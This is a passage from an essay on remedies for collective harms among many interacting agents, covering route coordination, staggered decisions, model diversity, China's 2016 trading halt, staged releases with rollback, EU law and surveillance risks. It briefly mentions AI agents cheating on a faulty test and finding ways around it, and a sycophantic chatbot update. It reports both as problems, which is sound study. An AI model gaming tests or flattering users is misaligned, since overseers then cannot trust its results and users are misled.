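Some remedies, such as coordinated route advice, avoid this problem by changing how agents affect one another, without charging them. In the Braess network, a single service for all drivers could send 500 over the link and 1,750 along each old route, which gives the same 64.7 minutes as the perfect toll. If it rotated the drivers, each would get the link one day in eight. But on the other seven days, a driver could save about 22 minutes by ignoring the advice. Coordination without tolls therefore suits vehicles that follow instructions, such as a company's own fleet, better than it suits the public.

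Varied timing is easier to achieve. In the earlier two-road example, 10,000 drivers overshot chaotically because they all reacted to the previous day's travel times. If only a fifth of them reconsider their route each day, the share on road A falls smoothly from 50% to 40%, 33%, 28% and 26%, then settles at 25%. The average trip over the first eight days takes about 80 minutes instead of 95. Small deviations from the equilibrium die out as long as fewer than about 53% of drivers reconsider each day. An app maker could stagger these decisions by updating its advice for different customers on different days, without needing to know anyone's preferences.

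Slower reactions do not help against every harm. The new link in the Braess network is always faster than the old routes, so all drivers eventually use it even if they react slowly. Their slower switch does give the city more time to notice the problem.

Diversity works on a similar principle. Suppose 100 trading programs each have a 5% chance of misreading a piece of news and selling by mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that 20 or more sell together is about one in ten million. If all 100 rely on the same model and make the same error, there is a 5% chance that they all sell. The average number of errors is five in both cases, so testing the programs one at a time would not reveal the difference. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the risks of groups of AI agents. A regulator who wants diversity has to know which model each company uses, and programs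 with different names may still share training data and therefore errors.

Designers can also cut a particular connection between AI agents. Rejecting agents' cheats gave weak protection when other agents could still read the rejected code. Removing that code from the shared record is an obvious next step, though agents already looking for a way around a faulty test may find one on their own.

### A trading halt that backfired

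Stock exchanges interrupt trading when prices fall too far, to give people time to think and to stop programs from reacting to one another. In the United States, trading in shares pauses for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% and again at 13%, and stops for the day at 20%. The exchange only has to watch one public number and does not need to know why it is falling.

China introduced a similar rule on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

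The likely reason is that the two limits were so close together. After the first pause, investors knew that another small fall would stop them from selling until the next day, so they hurried to sell, which brought the second limit closer. China's securities regulator acknowledged this "magnet effect". In the terms used earlier, the halt was a perverse outcome, since a rule meant to calm the market gave people a reason to panic. The episode shows that a remedy becomes part of the system and that agents respond to it as they do to everything else. How much of the fall the rule caused is unclear, because prices were already under pressure for other reasons. The American limits are further apart, with gaps of 6 and 7 percentage points.

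### Releasing a system in stages

A company that cannot predict how a remedy or a new AI system will work can release it to a small share of users first and keep the ability to undo the release. Staged release requires less theory than any other remedy. If a chatbot has 500 million weekly users and the first stage covers 1%, a harmful version reaches 5 million people instead of 500 million. OpenAI's sycophantic update, by contrast, reached everyone within two days.

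Staged release works poorly if the company only checks whether each stage is worse than the original situation. In the Braess network, the average trip takes 64.7 minutes with 500 drivers on the link and 65 with 1,000, so neither stage is worse than the original 65. Comparing the two stages shows that the second 500 drivers made the average trip longer. A city that stops expanding the release when the average begins to rise would stay close to the best result without knowing the formulas. But it would need accurate measurements, because ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide a change of 0.3 minutes.

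Some harms appear only at full scale. For example, an AI assistant for job seekers gives its first user a large advantage but harms others too little to measure. In the simulated market with pump-and-dump schemes, a smaller share of harmful agents was enough to be dangerous when the population was larger. Each stage of a rollout should therefore cover a whole town or market where possible, so that the people in it mostly affect one another.

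Reversing a release also takes preparation. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish reversible side effects from irreversible ones, and many collective harms fall somewhere between the two. A city can close a road overnight, but people can keep habits they formed under a recommender, as the experiment with X's ranked feed showed. A company can prepare by keeping the old model and a copy of the data from before the release, and by deciding in advance which measurement will trigger a rollback. Otherwise the system's developers will have to decide under pressure, when they have the strongest reasons to explain away a bad result.

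European law already requires some companies to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them. Article 35 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify, such as changing a service's design or testing and adapting its recommender. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Neither article prescribes staged release or a tested rollback procedure. The duty to mitigate also depends on which risks the company has identified, so a platform that never looks for a collective harm has little obligation to mitigate it, although regulators can challenge a careless assessment.

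### Surveillance and power

An AI system that steers a whole society would have to observe it, and whoever runs the system would decide what counts as harm. Critics have good reason to fear this combination. Data collected to prevent traffic jams also reveal where people worship, whom they visit and which protests they attend. An operator that can adjust social media feeds to reduce polarisation can use the same controls to weaken its opponents. Even an honest operator has to choose a measure of welfare. The planner in *LLM Economist*, for example, gives a worker who earns $20,000 five times the weight of one who earns $100,000. People would disagree about this weighting, and data cannot settle the disagreement.

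One way to limit the collection of personal data is to rely on public indicators that describe the whole population, such as total travel time or average prices. The flat toll in the Braess network requires no live data about anyone. This approach helps but is incomplete. New York needs cameras to collect its toll, and averages can hide which groups lose, so protecting minorities may require more personal data. Hammond and colleagues list privacy-preserving monitoring as a research direction.

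Independent audits can show whether an operator pursues its stated aim. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to undergo such an audit every year. But the platform pays the auditor, and an audit against a stated aim does not establish that the aim is good.

The people affected should take part in that decision. In *LLM Economist*, workers could also vote each year on who set the taxes. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the winner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner's policy. These are only language models imitating voters, but the result in the small group is familiar from politics. Participation has to include rights that a majority cannot vote away and a way for individuals to challenge decisions about them.

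The objection is weakest where people broadly agree on the harm and a crude remedy works nearly as well as a precise one. For example, with 4,000 drivers, the perfect toll saves each driver only 0.3 minutes compared with closing the link, which hardly justifies tracking anybody. The objection is much stronger for social media feeds and personal assistants, where the harm lies in what people believe or want. An operator cannot measure such harm without judging people's opinions, so these systems provide the strongest case for leaving the controls with users or not building them.
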